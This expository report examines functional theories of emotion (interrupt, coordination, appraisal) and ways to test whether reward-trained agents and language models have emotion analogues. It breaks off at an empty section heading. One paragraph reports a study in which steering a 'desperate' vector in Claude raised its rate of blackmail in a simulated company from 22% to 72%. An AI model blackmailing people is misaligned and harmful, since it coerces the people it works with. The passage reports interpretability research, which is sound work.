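# Functional theories of emotion, and how to judge whether trained agents have analogues

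## What emotions are for, and how artificial agents learn

A functional theory of emotion explains an emotion by the problem it solves for the creature that has it. On this account, fear is the set of changes that gets an animal away from danger in time. Its attention goes to the threat, its heart speeds up, and it freezes or runs. Biologists and psychologists developed these theories for humans and other animals. More recently, engineers have trained artificial agents by rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest, and some of these agents act in ways an onlooker would call fearful or curious. An analogue of an emotion is a state that serves the same function, whatever its origin. It is harder to determine whether an agent has such a state than whether it appears to.

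### A crab and a program

Magee and Elwood (2013), in *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning*, put 90 shore crabs, one at a time, into a brightly lit tank with a dark shelter at either end. Shore crabs strongly prefer the dark. One shelter was safe. In the other, wires looped round the crab's legs delivered a brief electric shock every five seconds until the crab left or two minutes ran out. A shock in the first of the ten trials had no effect on the crab's next choice, but crabs shocked in the second trial were more likely to switch shelters in the third. The same effect appeared in four later trials. A growing share of crabs also left the shock shelter for the light, while no crab left the safe one.

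In a standard teaching exercise in machine learning, a program moves around a grid of squares and loses one point per move. A strip of squares called "the cliff" runs along one edge. If the program steps onto it, it loses a hundred points and goes back to the start. At first this happens over and over. After a few hundred attempts, a program using one common learning method settles on a route that stays well away from the cliff but is longer than necessary.

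Both the crab and the program avoid a place where something bad happened, but this behaviour alone doesn't show a deeper similarity. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* that avoidance in an animal may come from a reflex, learning, fear or the bare detection of damage. Magee and Elwood likewise call their results consistent with pain in crabs but say that such results would not prove it.

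Their last test is more informative than the avoidance itself. They turned some of the crabs to face the other way before releasing them, and those crabs typically walked into the shelter where they had been shocked. So the crabs had learned whether to walk left or right, not how to recognise the shelter. The earlier trials could not have shown this. To distinguish a shared function from a surface resemblance, researchers need interventions like this one, in which they change the situation or the inner state and observe what follows.

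### Feeling, function and mechanism

*Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the situation dangerous, their heart rate rises, and they feel afraid. People who ask whether the hiker, a crab or a program "has fear" may be asking about what the state feels like, what function it serves, or what mechanism carries out that function.

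Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, makes nearly the same distinctions, separating a phenomenal level (what it is like for the system), a functional level (what causal role the state plays) and a structural level (how the states relate to one another and how the system moves among them). Her structural level is a little narrower than mechanism in the ordinary sense. She keeps it apart from function because different internal organisations can produce the same output, and that reason applies to mechanism too.

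Researchers can study what an emotion does without settling what it feels like. A physiologist, for example, can study how the rise in heart rate during fear supplies more oxygen. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* treats conscious feeling as one of several components of an emotion, each able to operate partly independently of the others. Animal researchers have relied heavily on this view because, as *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* acknowledges, they have no reliable access to what animals feel. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs takes the same approach in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026), where he defines emotions as functional states and adds that this leaves entirely open whether animals consciously experience them.

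Different mechanisms can serve the same emotional function. A frightened animal stays wary for a while after the threat has gone, and that persistence is part of what fear does. Adolphs describes two ways in which nervous systems seem to produce it. Neurons can excite one another in loops, so that activity continues without further input, or they can release slow-acting chemicals called neuropeptides, whose effects linger. An engineer could give a robot the same persistence by storing a number in memory and letting it decay. Someone who looked only for neuropeptides would miss the other two mechanisms.

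The remaining questions are about function and mechanism. This report leaves open whether any artificial system feels anything, and its argument does not depend on the answer.

### Learning from reward

The grid program uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation, such as which square the grid program occupies. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving up or left. The *policy* is the rule, possibly with some randomness, that picks an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that is negative if the reward is a penalty. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

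Rewards that lie further off usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and set somewhere between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. With γ at 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so ten points three steps away are worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 7.29, now. Discounting makes it possible to put one number on a whole future. The *value* V of a state is the agent's learned estimate of the discounted reward still to come from that state if it carries on with its present policy:

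V(state) = expected (first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …)

Reward and value are easy to confuse, but the difference is important for emotion. Reward measures how well things are going now, while value is a forecast of future reward. A square that gives no reward can still have a high value because it leads to squares that do, so an agent that chooses well bases its choices on value.

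The agent starts with poor forecasts and improves them by means of the *prediction error*, the gap between how well a step went and how well the forecast had it going:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

Suppose the agent stands on a square it values at 5. It moves, receives a reward of 0, and arrives on a square it values at 2. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2. The agent has lost no points, but its prospects are worse than it had estimated, and the error reflects this before the final outcome. The learning rule then adds a fraction of the error to the old estimate. If that fraction is a tenth, the value of the first square drops from 5 to 4.68.

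Applied repeatedly, this rule makes an agent avoid places where nothing bad has ever happened. Suppose all values start at zero and each correction moves the estimate by half the error. The agent steps from square A onto a trap, loses 10 points, and the attempt ends. The error is −10, so A's value falls to −5. On the next attempt, the agent walks from square B to square A and neither gains nor loses points, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, so B's value falls to −2.25. The agent has never lost points at B, whose low value comes entirely from the trap two steps away, but an agent that favors higher-valued squares will now tend to avoid B as well.

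Engineers have often deliberately given names such as "fear" to quantities in learning agents. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning agents. In this work, the designer assigns an emotion to some quantity in the learning problem, such as the value function, rather than the agent learning it. The designer may then use the emotion to speed up learning or to control a robot's facial expressions. This can be useful engineering, but the label is not evidence that the quantity functions as the emotion does. In biology, Adolphs similarly finds it unclear whether the brain's reward system should count as an emotion, because it serves motivation and learning so broadly and drives such diverse behaviours.

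Engineers commonly switch off learning once they put an agent to use. The agent keeps its policy, and in some designs its value estimates, but it no longer computes prediction errors. Anything emotion-like that consisted in the error signal would therefore disappear after training, which is not how emotions work in animals.

### Three kinds of system

Natural selection shaped the first kind, animals, over many generations by keeping traits that helped them survive and reproduce. Most animals also learn within a lifetime, and they have bodies to keep alive. Sinmez and colleagues stress that nervous systems evolved inside organisms that already had to maintain their metabolism, repair themselves and reproduce, whereas people build artificial networks to convert inputs into outputs.

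The grid program is an example of an agent trained only by reward. Such an agent starts with little or no knowledge and learns from rewards that a designer specifies. Its training includes no words or pictures of fear. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite iCub robots with battery sensors that moved less, and more cautiously, as their power ran down. They describe this behaviour as anxiety-like and attribute it to the threat an empty battery posed to the task, since no programmer had labelled it an emotion.

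Developers first train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to predict the next word across a very large body of human writing. They then train the models with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on people's ratings of the answers or automatic checks of whether a task succeeded.

Language models need separate treatment because of that first stage. Human writing is full of frightened, guilty and furious people, and a system that predicts such writing well has to keep track of who is frightened and what frightened people do. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that training also pushes a model to act like a character with human-like characteristics, so it might naturally develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. When a language model avoids something, the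 first question is therefore whether it learned to do so from human writing, a question that doesn't arise for a crab or a grid program.

Adolphs compares language models to S.M., a patient with complete damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She did not acquire fear through conditioning and handled snakes and spiders without apparent alarm, but she could still describe perfectly well what frightens people and how frightened people behave. She had the concept of fear without the state, which, Adolphs writes, is just what a language model would have.

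The comparison with S.M. may understate the role of emotion representations in the models. Her concept of fear did not stop her from touching the snakes. But Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, and changing these vectors altered what the model did. This does not establish whether the representations have the function that fear has in an animal.

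It is easy to misclassify how a system learned. Li and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, under the heading of pure reinforcement learning, and suggest that its "eureka moments" make it appear to feel something like satisfaction. Its developers skipped the usual step of training on worked examples, but they started with a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text, in which people exclaim when they solve problems. The model's exclamations are therefore weak evidence about what reward alone produces. They would be much stronger evidence if they came from an agent that had never been trained on human text.

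### Would any capable agent end up with emotions?

Some researchers expect artificial agents to end up with something like emotions. Adolphs gives the most concrete reason: emotions sit between reflexes, which are too narrow and rigid, and deliberate planning, which is too slow when a tiger is charging. He thinks an engineer building an artificial system to fill that gap would arrive at many of the same features. Any agent with limited time and computation faces some version of the problem. Others see human emotions as one lineage's solution, built from the parts our ancestors happened to have. Some biological evidence supports this view too. Adolphs traces emotional states in vertebrates to a conserved set of structures deep in the brain, and an agent with no metabolism to maintain may never need what those structures provide.

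Octopuses suggest that similar problems produce similar solutions, but the evidence is not decisive. Their nervous system evolved independently of ours, yet Adolphs notes that a threatened octopus inflates itself much as a mammal's hair stands on end, and Sinmez and colleagues report that octopuses learned to avoid a chamber they associated with an injection of acid. However, Sinmez and colleagues also trace at least 30 neuropeptide systems back to the common ancestor of the two major branches of animals to which octopuses and humans belong, so the two nervous systems evolved separately but partly from the same chemistry. Agents trained only by reward share no ancestry with us, which makes them a cleaner test than any animal, provided that researchers look at more than whether the agents avoid penalized squares.

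The answer affects what we should expect AI systems to reliably seek and avoid. Square B shows that a reward-trained agent can learn to avoid things its designers never penalised. If emotion-like control is a general solution, the problems an agent faced in training are a guide to its later behaviour, and we might expect it to be wary in situations where a single mistake used to be ruinous. If emotions are specific to our lineage, human intuitions about fear or spite will mislead us about reward-trained agents, though they could still work fairly well for language models, which learned from human writing.

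In a simulated company, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" vector in the language model Claude and suppressed the "calm" one, and the model's rate of blackmail rose from 22% to 72%. Steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), who cite these figures in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, deny that such vectors amount to functional emotions, because they find no sustained reorganisation of the model's processing, such as a narrowing of attention. Steering the vectors changed the model's behaviour whether or not they count as emotions. The disagreement still matters for predicting later behaviour, because a state that reorganises processing and persists, as fear does, could carry over from one task into another, while a passing effect of the text should fade once the text changes.

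## Describing an emotion by what it does: attention, priorities and appraisal

Whether Claude's emotion vectors count as functional emotions depends on what an emotion has to do. Long before language models, psychologists and computer scientists described emotions as alarms that take over attention, as programs that coordinate the rest of the mind, or as evaluations of how events bear on one's goals. These descriptions overlap, but they lead researchers to look for different things in a machine.

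### Simon's interrupt

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs did not think as people do. He argued that human thinking involves emotion and almost always serves several motives at once, and that programs had neither feature. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon set out to show how a program could have both.

Simon's argument starts from a limit on attention. He estimated that the mind can work on only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in a tenth of a second, so it has to do most things one after another. A serial processor like this can organise its work as a hierarchy of goals. For example, to reach the 1400 block of a street, you walk a block, cross the intersection and repeat until the number is right, and walking each block consists of steps with the left and right foot. Each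 task needs a rule for stopping, such as when you have succeeded, the result is good enough, time has run out or you have tried everything you know.

Simon argues that a creature with many needs can choose among them without emotions. Goals can wait in a queue, so a hungry animal finishes what it is doing before it looks for food. This works as long as its needs take up a small part of its time and it gets hungry well before it would starve. A single goal can also include several conditions, such as eating dinner while wearing a dinner jacket.

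The queue fails when something can't wait. An animal that finishes drinking before it responds to a crocodile will probably die. Simon concludes that a serial processor in an unpredictable world needs an interrupt, a process that keeps checking for urgent events while the main task runs and can suspend that task. The system may later resume the task or abandon it. The checking doesn't require a parallel processor, because a single processor can switch rapidly between checking and the main task. Simon identifies emotion with this interruption mechanism. Sudden events, urgent bodily needs and memories that arouse anxiety can all trigger it.

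This account predicts that emotion should fade as a situation becomes familiar, because the system learns to build the necessary checks into its main task. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can ride and talk at the same time. Interruptions should also affect learning. A hungry rat looking for food in a maze can learn where it will get a shock, although the shock has nothing to do with the food. Simon predicts that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and so would learn less about the shock. An experimenter could run a similar test on an artificial agent by raising the reward for its main task.

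However, interruption is too broad a criterion for emotion. Pain also interrupts, as the book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts* acknowledges, and so does a sudden craving for chocolate. An ordinary computer meets both of Simon's requirements when it suspends its current work because someone presses a key, but nobody thinks it has an analogue of fear. The criterion is also too narrow, since Simon concedes that it probably doesn't explain why music moves people. Nor can it be used to distinguish between emotions such as fear and anger, which both suspend the current task.

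The chapter distinguishes detecting a threat from fear, which is useful when considering machines. A system can detect a threat but rate it as too minor or too distant to justify an interruption. For example, a robot might label an approaching car "dangerous" and continue planning its route, without the interruption that fear would cause.

### Is the emotion useful, or only the alarm?

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) traced emotions to interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. When an event fulfils or violates one motive, it can disturb processes that serve other motives. They argued that researchers have to study the architecture of the whole mind to understand emotions.

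The title suggests that robots will need emotions, and some readers took it that way. *Analysis of a model of emotions* cites the paper among works claiming that a machine with limited power and knowledge would have to be emotional to survive. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, rejects this reading. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world does need alarms, quick and rather stupid mechanisms that detect urgency and redirect other processes. Any robot with such alarms can get into states where one process disrupts another, and many of the states we call emotional are like this. But it doesn't follow that the disruption is useful, since an alarm that can interrupt other processes in an emergency can also interrupt them when nothing is wrong.

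Sloman finds the same mistake in a well-known argument by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Damasio observed that damage to the frontal lobes impairs both intelligence and emotion, and concluded that intelligence requires emotion. But both could depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other.

If Sloman is right, a state in a trained agent might look like panic and come from a useful alarm without helping the agent. Researchers would have to show that the state helps the agent handle urgent events, for example by suppressing it and checking whether the agent does worse.

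Sloman also points out that many important emotions last for years. Someone who is grieving may go hours without thinking of the loss, until something reminds them of it. Sloman treats grief and jealousy as dispositions that are dormant most of the time, so an experimenter who looked only for a continuously active state would miss them.

### Signals that change the whole system

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, extended Simon's account to explain how emotions differ from one another. They describe the mind as many semi-independent processors, each with its own goal, that communicate in two ways. Some messages have content, such as an instruction to a lower-level process or a report of what it found. The other kind of message is an emotion signal, which has no such content and spreads through the system like a hormone, turning some processors on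 and others off and holding the system in one of a few modes. It can act fast because no processor has to interpret it.

Suppose you are alone in the house watching television and hear a door open. You stop following the programme and get ready to escape or respond, and you stay wary for some time afterwards. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's account, the emotion changes your priorities and keeps the new ones in place until you have dealt with the danger or given up.

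These signals occur at junctures in a plan, typically when its estimated chance of success changes. If you are achieving your subgoals, you are happy and carry on. If a major plan fails, you are sad, and you do nothing or look for a new plan. A threat to self-preservation produces anxiety, which makes you stop and watch your surroundings, or escape. An obstacle to an active plan produces anger, which makes you try harder or attack. The theory's fifth basic emotion, disgust, makes you reject something that tastes bad.

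Reward-trained agents have a signal that resembles part of what Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe. The prediction error also responds to a change in prospects and, as a single number, it also has no internal structure. But in the grid program it only corrects a value estimate. To fit the rest of their description, it would have to cause a lasting change in how the agent operates, for instance by making it gather more information before its next move.

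In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) emphasise coordination more than interruption. They see the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem. These programs can interfere with one another. For example, falling asleep would stop an animal from fleeing a lion. In their view, an emotion is a higher-level program that turns some of these programs off, turns others on and adjusts the rest to suit the situation.

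Cosmides and Tooby's main example is a person alone at night who may be being followed. The person hears creaks and rustles more easily, because they need less evidence before reacting and accept more false alarms as a result. Hunger and pain recede. The person starts to see a hallway closet as a hiding place and tries to remember where there was a tree they could climb. If the stalker is a lion, they may freeze or run depending on whether it has seen them. Their heart rate may rise for flight or fall for immobility. Cosmides and Tooby list ten kinds of change and define the emotion by the whole configuration, whether or not the person reports feeling afraid.

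They expect an emotion only for situations that recurred often, with a reliable structure and recognisable cues, and in which mistakes had serious consequences. The situation must also have required coordination between programs, since programs that never conflict don't need a coordinator. In the grid program's case, the cliff recurs, is easy to recognise and has serious consequences if stepped onto, but the program has only one policy and nothing to coordinate. By their criteria, we shouldn't expect it to have an emotion, however carefully it avoids the cliff.

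A common objection to evolutionary explanations of this kind is that a theorist can invent an ancestral problem to fit almost any reaction. Cosmides and Tooby answer that a true adaptation should closely match the details of the problem, whereas a by-product should not. They suggest that the physical damage from stress is a by-product of the fight-or-flight system. The objection has less force for trained agents because engineers can record what an agent encountered in training. Unlike researchers studying human ancestors, they can also train a second agent without the supposed problem and see whether the state still appears.

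### Appraisal and the threatened job

Two people can react differently to the same news, which the alarm and coordination accounts of emotion don't explain. Appraisal theorists attribute the difference to how each person evaluates what the news means for them. Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, distinguish this evaluation from knowledge of the facts, since people who agree on every fact can still feel different emotions.

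In one theory, a person appraises an event by answering six questions. Does it matter to my goals? Does it help or hinder them? Who deserves the credit or blame? Can I act to improve the situation? Can I cope with it emotionally? Do I expect things to get better or worse, whether or not I act? The first two answers determine whether the person has a stake in the event and whether it is good or bad news, and the other four determine which emotion follows.

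An employee learns that her company plans to cut jobs in her department. She needs her job, so the news matters to her and is bad. If she had already decided to resign, she might feel very little. The table applies Smith and Lazarus's analysis to five versions of her situation.

| What she believes | Decisive appraisal | Emotion | What the emotion promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She might lose her post, and she isn't sure she could bear it | Uncertain ability to cope emotionally | Anxiety | Avoiding the harm |
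| Her manager picked her post to protect a friend | Someone else is to blame | Anger | Removing the source of the harm |
| Her own mistake lost the client who paid for the whole team | She is to blame | Guilt | Making amends |
| Her post has gone and nothing will bring it back | She can do nothing and expects no improvement | Sadness | Letting go and seeking help |
| Another department is hiring and may take her | Things could improve | Hope | Continuing to try |

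The employee's anxiety turns to anger when she knows who caused the cuts and believes that person had a choice. If she learns that her manager had no choice, Smith and Lazarus expect her anger to subside or to turn on someone who did, such as the company's owners. Anxiety turns into sadness when uncertainty about the harm becomes certainty that it is permanent. Behaviour changes too, so an agent that keeps trying to avoid a loss after it has become irreversible lacks part of what distinguishes anxiety from sadness.

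Smith and Lazarus hold that anyone who makes a given appraisal will have the corresponding emotion, whatever the circumstances. According to Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, most appraisal theorists are more cautious and accept that some emotional changes occur without appraisal. Appraisal also does not require conscious reasoning. Moors and colleagues describe it as often automatic, and it may consist only of a learned association. The theory can therefore apply to animals and, in principle, to simple agents without language.

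The psychologist Klaus Scherer proposed that these evaluations happen in sequence. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* summarises his model as four checks. The employee sees an email about restructuring and registers that it is new and concerns her, which is the relevance check. She then considers the implications, such as who caused the cuts, how likely she is to lose her post and how soon. Next she assesses her coping potential, meaning whether anyone can control the outcome, whether she has the power to influence it and whether she could adjust to it. Finally, she compares the event with her own standards and those of her group, and may decide that the selection was unfair. The chapter illustrates this last check with a teenager's first cigarette, which might bring pride at the thought of friends and shame at the thought of parents.

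Running the checks in order would suit a bounded agent, one with limited perception, memory, computation or time to learn, because the agent could dismiss most events at the relevance check and run the harder checks only on the few that matter. It is unsettled whether people follow such an order. Moors and colleagues explain that Scherer allows the checks to run in parallel but holds that they produce preliminary results in sequence, and that some other theorists consider even this too restrictive.

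Lazarus and Scherer also disagree about what happens after the appraisals. Lazarus holds that they combine into a pattern that determines the emotion, and that this pattern produces the changes in body and behaviour. Scherer holds that each appraisal has its own effect, so a judgement of urgency might speed up a response while a judgement of low power makes it more submissive. If Scherer is right, an agent could have everything needed to respond as a frightened animal does without having a single internal "fear" state for researchers to find.

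### Which unit should researchers look for?

Oatley and Johnson-Laird based their five basic emotions partly on evidence that people across cultures recognise the same facial expressions. On this view, fear and anger are distinct states that all humans share, and each should have characteristic effects. Appraisal theorists break emotions into smaller components, such as relevance, certainty and control, and regard "fear" as a name for one range of the many possible combinations.

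In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses concepts learned from experience and culture to make sense of bodily sensations in context. Barrett denies that humans are born with a fixed set of emotions. In her view, instances of fear can vary widely and need not share any one bodily or neural feature.

Studies of bodily responses give Barrett some support. In 2018 Erika Siegel, Barrett and others pooled 202 laboratory studies of heart rate, sweating and other involuntary responses during emotion. People's bodies responded, but the patterns did not clearly separate one emotion from another, and responses during the same emotion varied considerably. Defenders of basic emotions reply that film clips and similar laboratory methods produce weak or mixed emotions, which could blur real differences.

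Single brain regions have not provided clear signatures either. Moors and colleagues report that the amygdala, once thought to be specific to fear, is also involved in judging novelty, relevance to goals and pleasantness. This is compatible with the case of S.M., the patient with amygdala damage, because a region can be necessary for ordinary fear and still do other things. Researchers such as Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar have instead looked at activity across many regions, and their classifiers identify people's emotions from brain scans more accurately than chance. Barrett replies that a classifier can succeed using an average pattern that no individual brain shows, just as families can average 2.4 children although no family has 2.4.

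The appraisal theorists Smith and Lazarus cite evidence that the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown becomes active when people judge that something is blocking their goals, possibly across a wide range of emotions. If that holds up, frowning is a sign of that appraisal, which anger and sadness share, rather than of a particular emotion.

Inconsistent bodily signatures are weaker evidence against a functional theory than against a theory that defines each emotion by its physiology. Cosmides and Tooby would expect a hiding person and a running person to have different heart rates. But they have to specify in advance which situation produces which response, or any result would fit their theory. Their approach also allows "fear" to cover several distinct programs. Sznycer et al. (2017), in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, limit this splitting by counting a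 predator and a threat to a relationship as two triggers for one emotion if both put the mind into the same configuration.

These choices change what researchers should look for in a machine. A researcher who believes in basic emotions should look for a small number of modes that affect most of the system and tend to exclude one another. An appraisal theorist should look for separate internal quantities, such as how bad an outcome is and whether the agent can prevent it, and should expect combinations that have no English name. A researcher who follows Barrett would ask which categories the system itself had learned, and would not treat the absence of a single fear signature as evidence against an analogue. A language model would have an obvious reason to learn human emotion categories, but a reward-trained agent would not.

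For agents trained only by reward, appraisals are probably the best place to start, because an experimenter can change them one at a time. For example, the experimenter can keep a penalty the same while giving the agent a way to avoid it or taking one away. Language models are again harder to judge because they learned from human writing, which describes how appraisals and emotions go together. *Driving the emotion process*, a chapter from research on the meaning of emotion words, classified 57% of cases correctly using seven appraisal factors. A language model could learn these patterns without having any state of its own that does what anger does.

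### Which artificial agents have Simon's bottleneck?

The grid program chooses afresh at every step, so it has no plan in progress that an emergency could suspend. If a new danger appeared and the program had learned how to respond to it, its next action would change. This is a limiting case of Simon's quick switching, in which the agent checks everything before every action. Simon's argument therefore gives no reason to expect an emotion here. If the program's avoidance of the cliff is an analogue of fear, it must be one for some other reason.

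Re-evaluating at every step works only when the steps are short, the agent can see the danger and re-evaluating takes little computation. A robot that needs five seconds to plan a route cannot plan a new one whenever something moves. Constant re-evaluation can also make an agent keep switching between two goals without reaching either. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* therefore recommends that an agent commit to one plan but remain open to interruption.

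Some reinforcement learning agents do make such commitments, so they have something to interrupt. They choose among routines that last many steps, such as "go to the door", and in the simplest designs they choose again only when the routine ends. An engineer can restore flexibility by having them compare the value of continuing with the value of switching at each step, but this takes more computation. An alarm that triggered the comparison only when something unexpected happened would take less, and is close to what Simon had in mind.

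Language-model agents have the bottleneck in some places but not others. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token can depend on all the text then available in its context, so a warning that appears there can change the very next word. But these agents also run commands that may take minutes or hours. In a simple set-up, the model computes nothing while it waits, so it cannot detect that a disk is filling up or that the user has changed their mind. The surrounding software has to detect this and intervene, for example with a timer or a stop button. Such a system has an interrupt, but an engineer wrote it, so it is not evidence about whether training tends to produce one.

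Training that lets an agent survive its mistakes also removes one reason for built-in emotional reactions. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* notes that self-preservation is hard to learn by trial and error, because an animal discovers that a situation is lethal only when it is too late. Evolution had to supply responses such as freezing and fleeing in advance. The grid program keeps what it learned each time it falls off the cliff, so it can learn by falling what an animal has to inherit. A robot that trains in the physical world and breaks when it falls is more like the animal, so its designers have more reason to build the reaction in.

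## Telling a shared function from a surface resemblance

Suppose a robot falls down a flight of stairs and afterwards keeps away from edges, and its engineers report that it has learned to fear heights. They may be right, but the same behaviour could come from a rule about edges written into its code, or from a language model that learned from human writing what people do near a drop. Someone judging the claim would look first at where the behaviour came from, then at how it unfolds, and then at what happens when an experimenter changes the robot's internal state. Even if all three support the claim, there would still be other explanations to rule out.

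### Where did the signal come from?

AI researchers of the 1970s often gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called these names wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott's advice, which the essay *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, was to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding.

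The same exercise works for emotions. If an engineer's code contains a variable called "fear", we can rename it G0034 and describe what it does. It may be a number that falls when the agent loses points and makes certain moves less likely. Any case for calling it fear then has to rest on that description. Test names need the same treatment. Melanie Mitchell points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, which has led to headlines claiming that computers read better than humans. Similarly, when a machine fills in an "anxiety questionnaire", the score may not measure anxiety.

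A label is harder to reject when it comes with a plausible formula. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens gives two formulas for control, the appraisal of how far one can influence what happens, and finds them equally plausible. One subtracts the value of the next state from the value of the current one, to measure how completely the agent has learned its situation. The other takes the gap between the best and the worst possible next state, to measure how much choice the agent has. The two formulas can give opposite results, as they do for an agent in a narrow corridor that it has walked a thousand times. Neighbouring squares have nearly the same value, so by the first measure the agent knows its situation thoroughly and is in control. But it can go only one way, so by the second measure it has no control.

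His remedy is to agree on tests before arguing about labels. Learned fear, for example, weakens when the expected harm stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. Anyone who equates a signal with fear should have to predict that it weakens in the same way on a shared task, and then show that it does. If the signal passes, critics who still reject the label should investigate why.

An analogue can have any origin, but the origin affects how strong the later evidence is. A hand-written alarm is no evidence about what training produces. Fearful behaviour is weak evidence in a system that learned from human writing, because the system may be imitating that writing. It is stronger evidence in an agent that learned without text and whose designers wrote in no emotion. Even then, the designers chose the rewards, so a robot's slow movement on a low battery is weaker evidence if they penalised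 it for moving fast in that state.

### Flies and a passing shadow

In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) compare researchers who study insects to a spaceship crew trying to tell whether approaching Martians have emotions. Flies have no human face to read and no amygdala to examine. Anderson and Adolphs propose that an emotion is a central state of the nervous system that causes many responses at once, and that such states share general properties whichever emotion is involved. They single out scalability, valence, persistence and generalization.

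Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, looked for these properties in fruit flies. They confined flies in an arena and repeatedly passed a dark paddle overhead, roughly like a predator's shadow, to test whether the flies' reactions were reflexes or expressed some internal state.

*Scalability* means that the response grows with its cause. The flies ran faster and hopped more as the number of passes increased. A stronger state can also produce a different kind of behaviour. Anderson and Adolphs mention octopuses, which rely on camouflage while a threat is distant but shoot ink and flee when it comes close.

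*Valence* means that the state is good or bad for the animal, and its simplest sign is approach or withdrawal. Hungry flies that had gathered on food withdrew when the shadow passed, even though this meant giving up something they wanted.

*Persistence* means that the state outlasts whatever set it off. After the paddle's shadow had gone, the flies stayed away from the food for several seconds, and for longer if the shadow had passed more often.

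*Generalization* means that a state set off in one situation changes behaviour in another. Gibson and colleagues count the interrupted meal as evidence of this, since the shadow had nothing to do with food. Anderson and Adolphs describe a more striking experiment, in which researchers shook honeybees vigorously and the bees then responded to ambiguous odours as if the odours were more likely to signal something bad.

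Gibson and colleagues reproduced the flies' behaviour mathematically by assuming a *leaky integrator*, a quantity that rises with each shadow and drains away in between. This one quantity accounts for both the persistence and the scaling. In an example with invented numbers, each shadow adds 1 to the level, which falls by a fifth every second. Three shadows a second apart put the level at 1, then 1.8, then 2.44. If a fly goes back to its food once the level is below 0.5, it returns about four seconds after a single shadow and about eight seconds after the last of three.

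The model also shows a weakness in the profile, which is that a very simple machine can fit it. With a few lines of code, a programmer could connect a leaky integrator to a toy robot's motors so that the robot speeds up and leaves its charger whenever a shadow passes. The robot would then show all four properties in some form. Hunger shows them too, and Anderson and Adolphs note that some researchers classify hunger as an emotion of the body's internal balance. So a good profile is evidence against a simple reflex, but it doesn't identify the emotion. Anderson and Adolphs accept this for insects. They don't ask whether flies have "fear", and they say flies' primitive emotion states need not be homologous to ours. Gibson adds, in Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, that the work can't show whether flies have feelings.

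In language models, the profile is even weaker evidence of a shared function, because novels describe characters who fit it. A frightened character is more frightened by ten gunshots than by one, stays jumpy afterwards and loses their appetite. A model that continues the story well will reproduce all of this.

### Changing the state

Observation can't establish that one internal state causes several behaviours, since each might have its own cause. Anderson and Adolphs base a better test on research into the daily clock of fruit flies. Geneticists found that altering a component of the clock itself shifted many daily rhythms together, while altering a single output of the clock changed only that rhythm. Likewise, if fear is a central state, strengthening or weakening it should shift many responses together.

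In one promising case, researchers found that activating or inhibiting a small cluster of neurons in flies changed several distinct aggressive behaviours together and in the same direction. In mammals, stimulating or damaging part of the amygdala similarly affects defensive behaviour, stress hormones and heart rate together.

Such experiments are easier on software. A researcher can copy an agent exactly, change one quantity in the copy, run both many times and put the quantity back. But a crude change can alter many behaviours because it damages the whole network, so the researcher has to check that unrelated abilities are intact. A negative result is ambiguous too. Anderson and Adolphs allow that evolution may have assembled emotions from several coupled systems, in which case no single change would alter all the behaviours associated with an emotion.

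Even a clean result shows only that the state causes the behaviour. It doesn't answer Sloman's question of whether the state helps the agent. Steering a language model with an emotion vector is also harder to interpret because researchers usually compute the vector from text about the emotion, so its content may still come from human descriptions.

### Was GPT-4 anxious?

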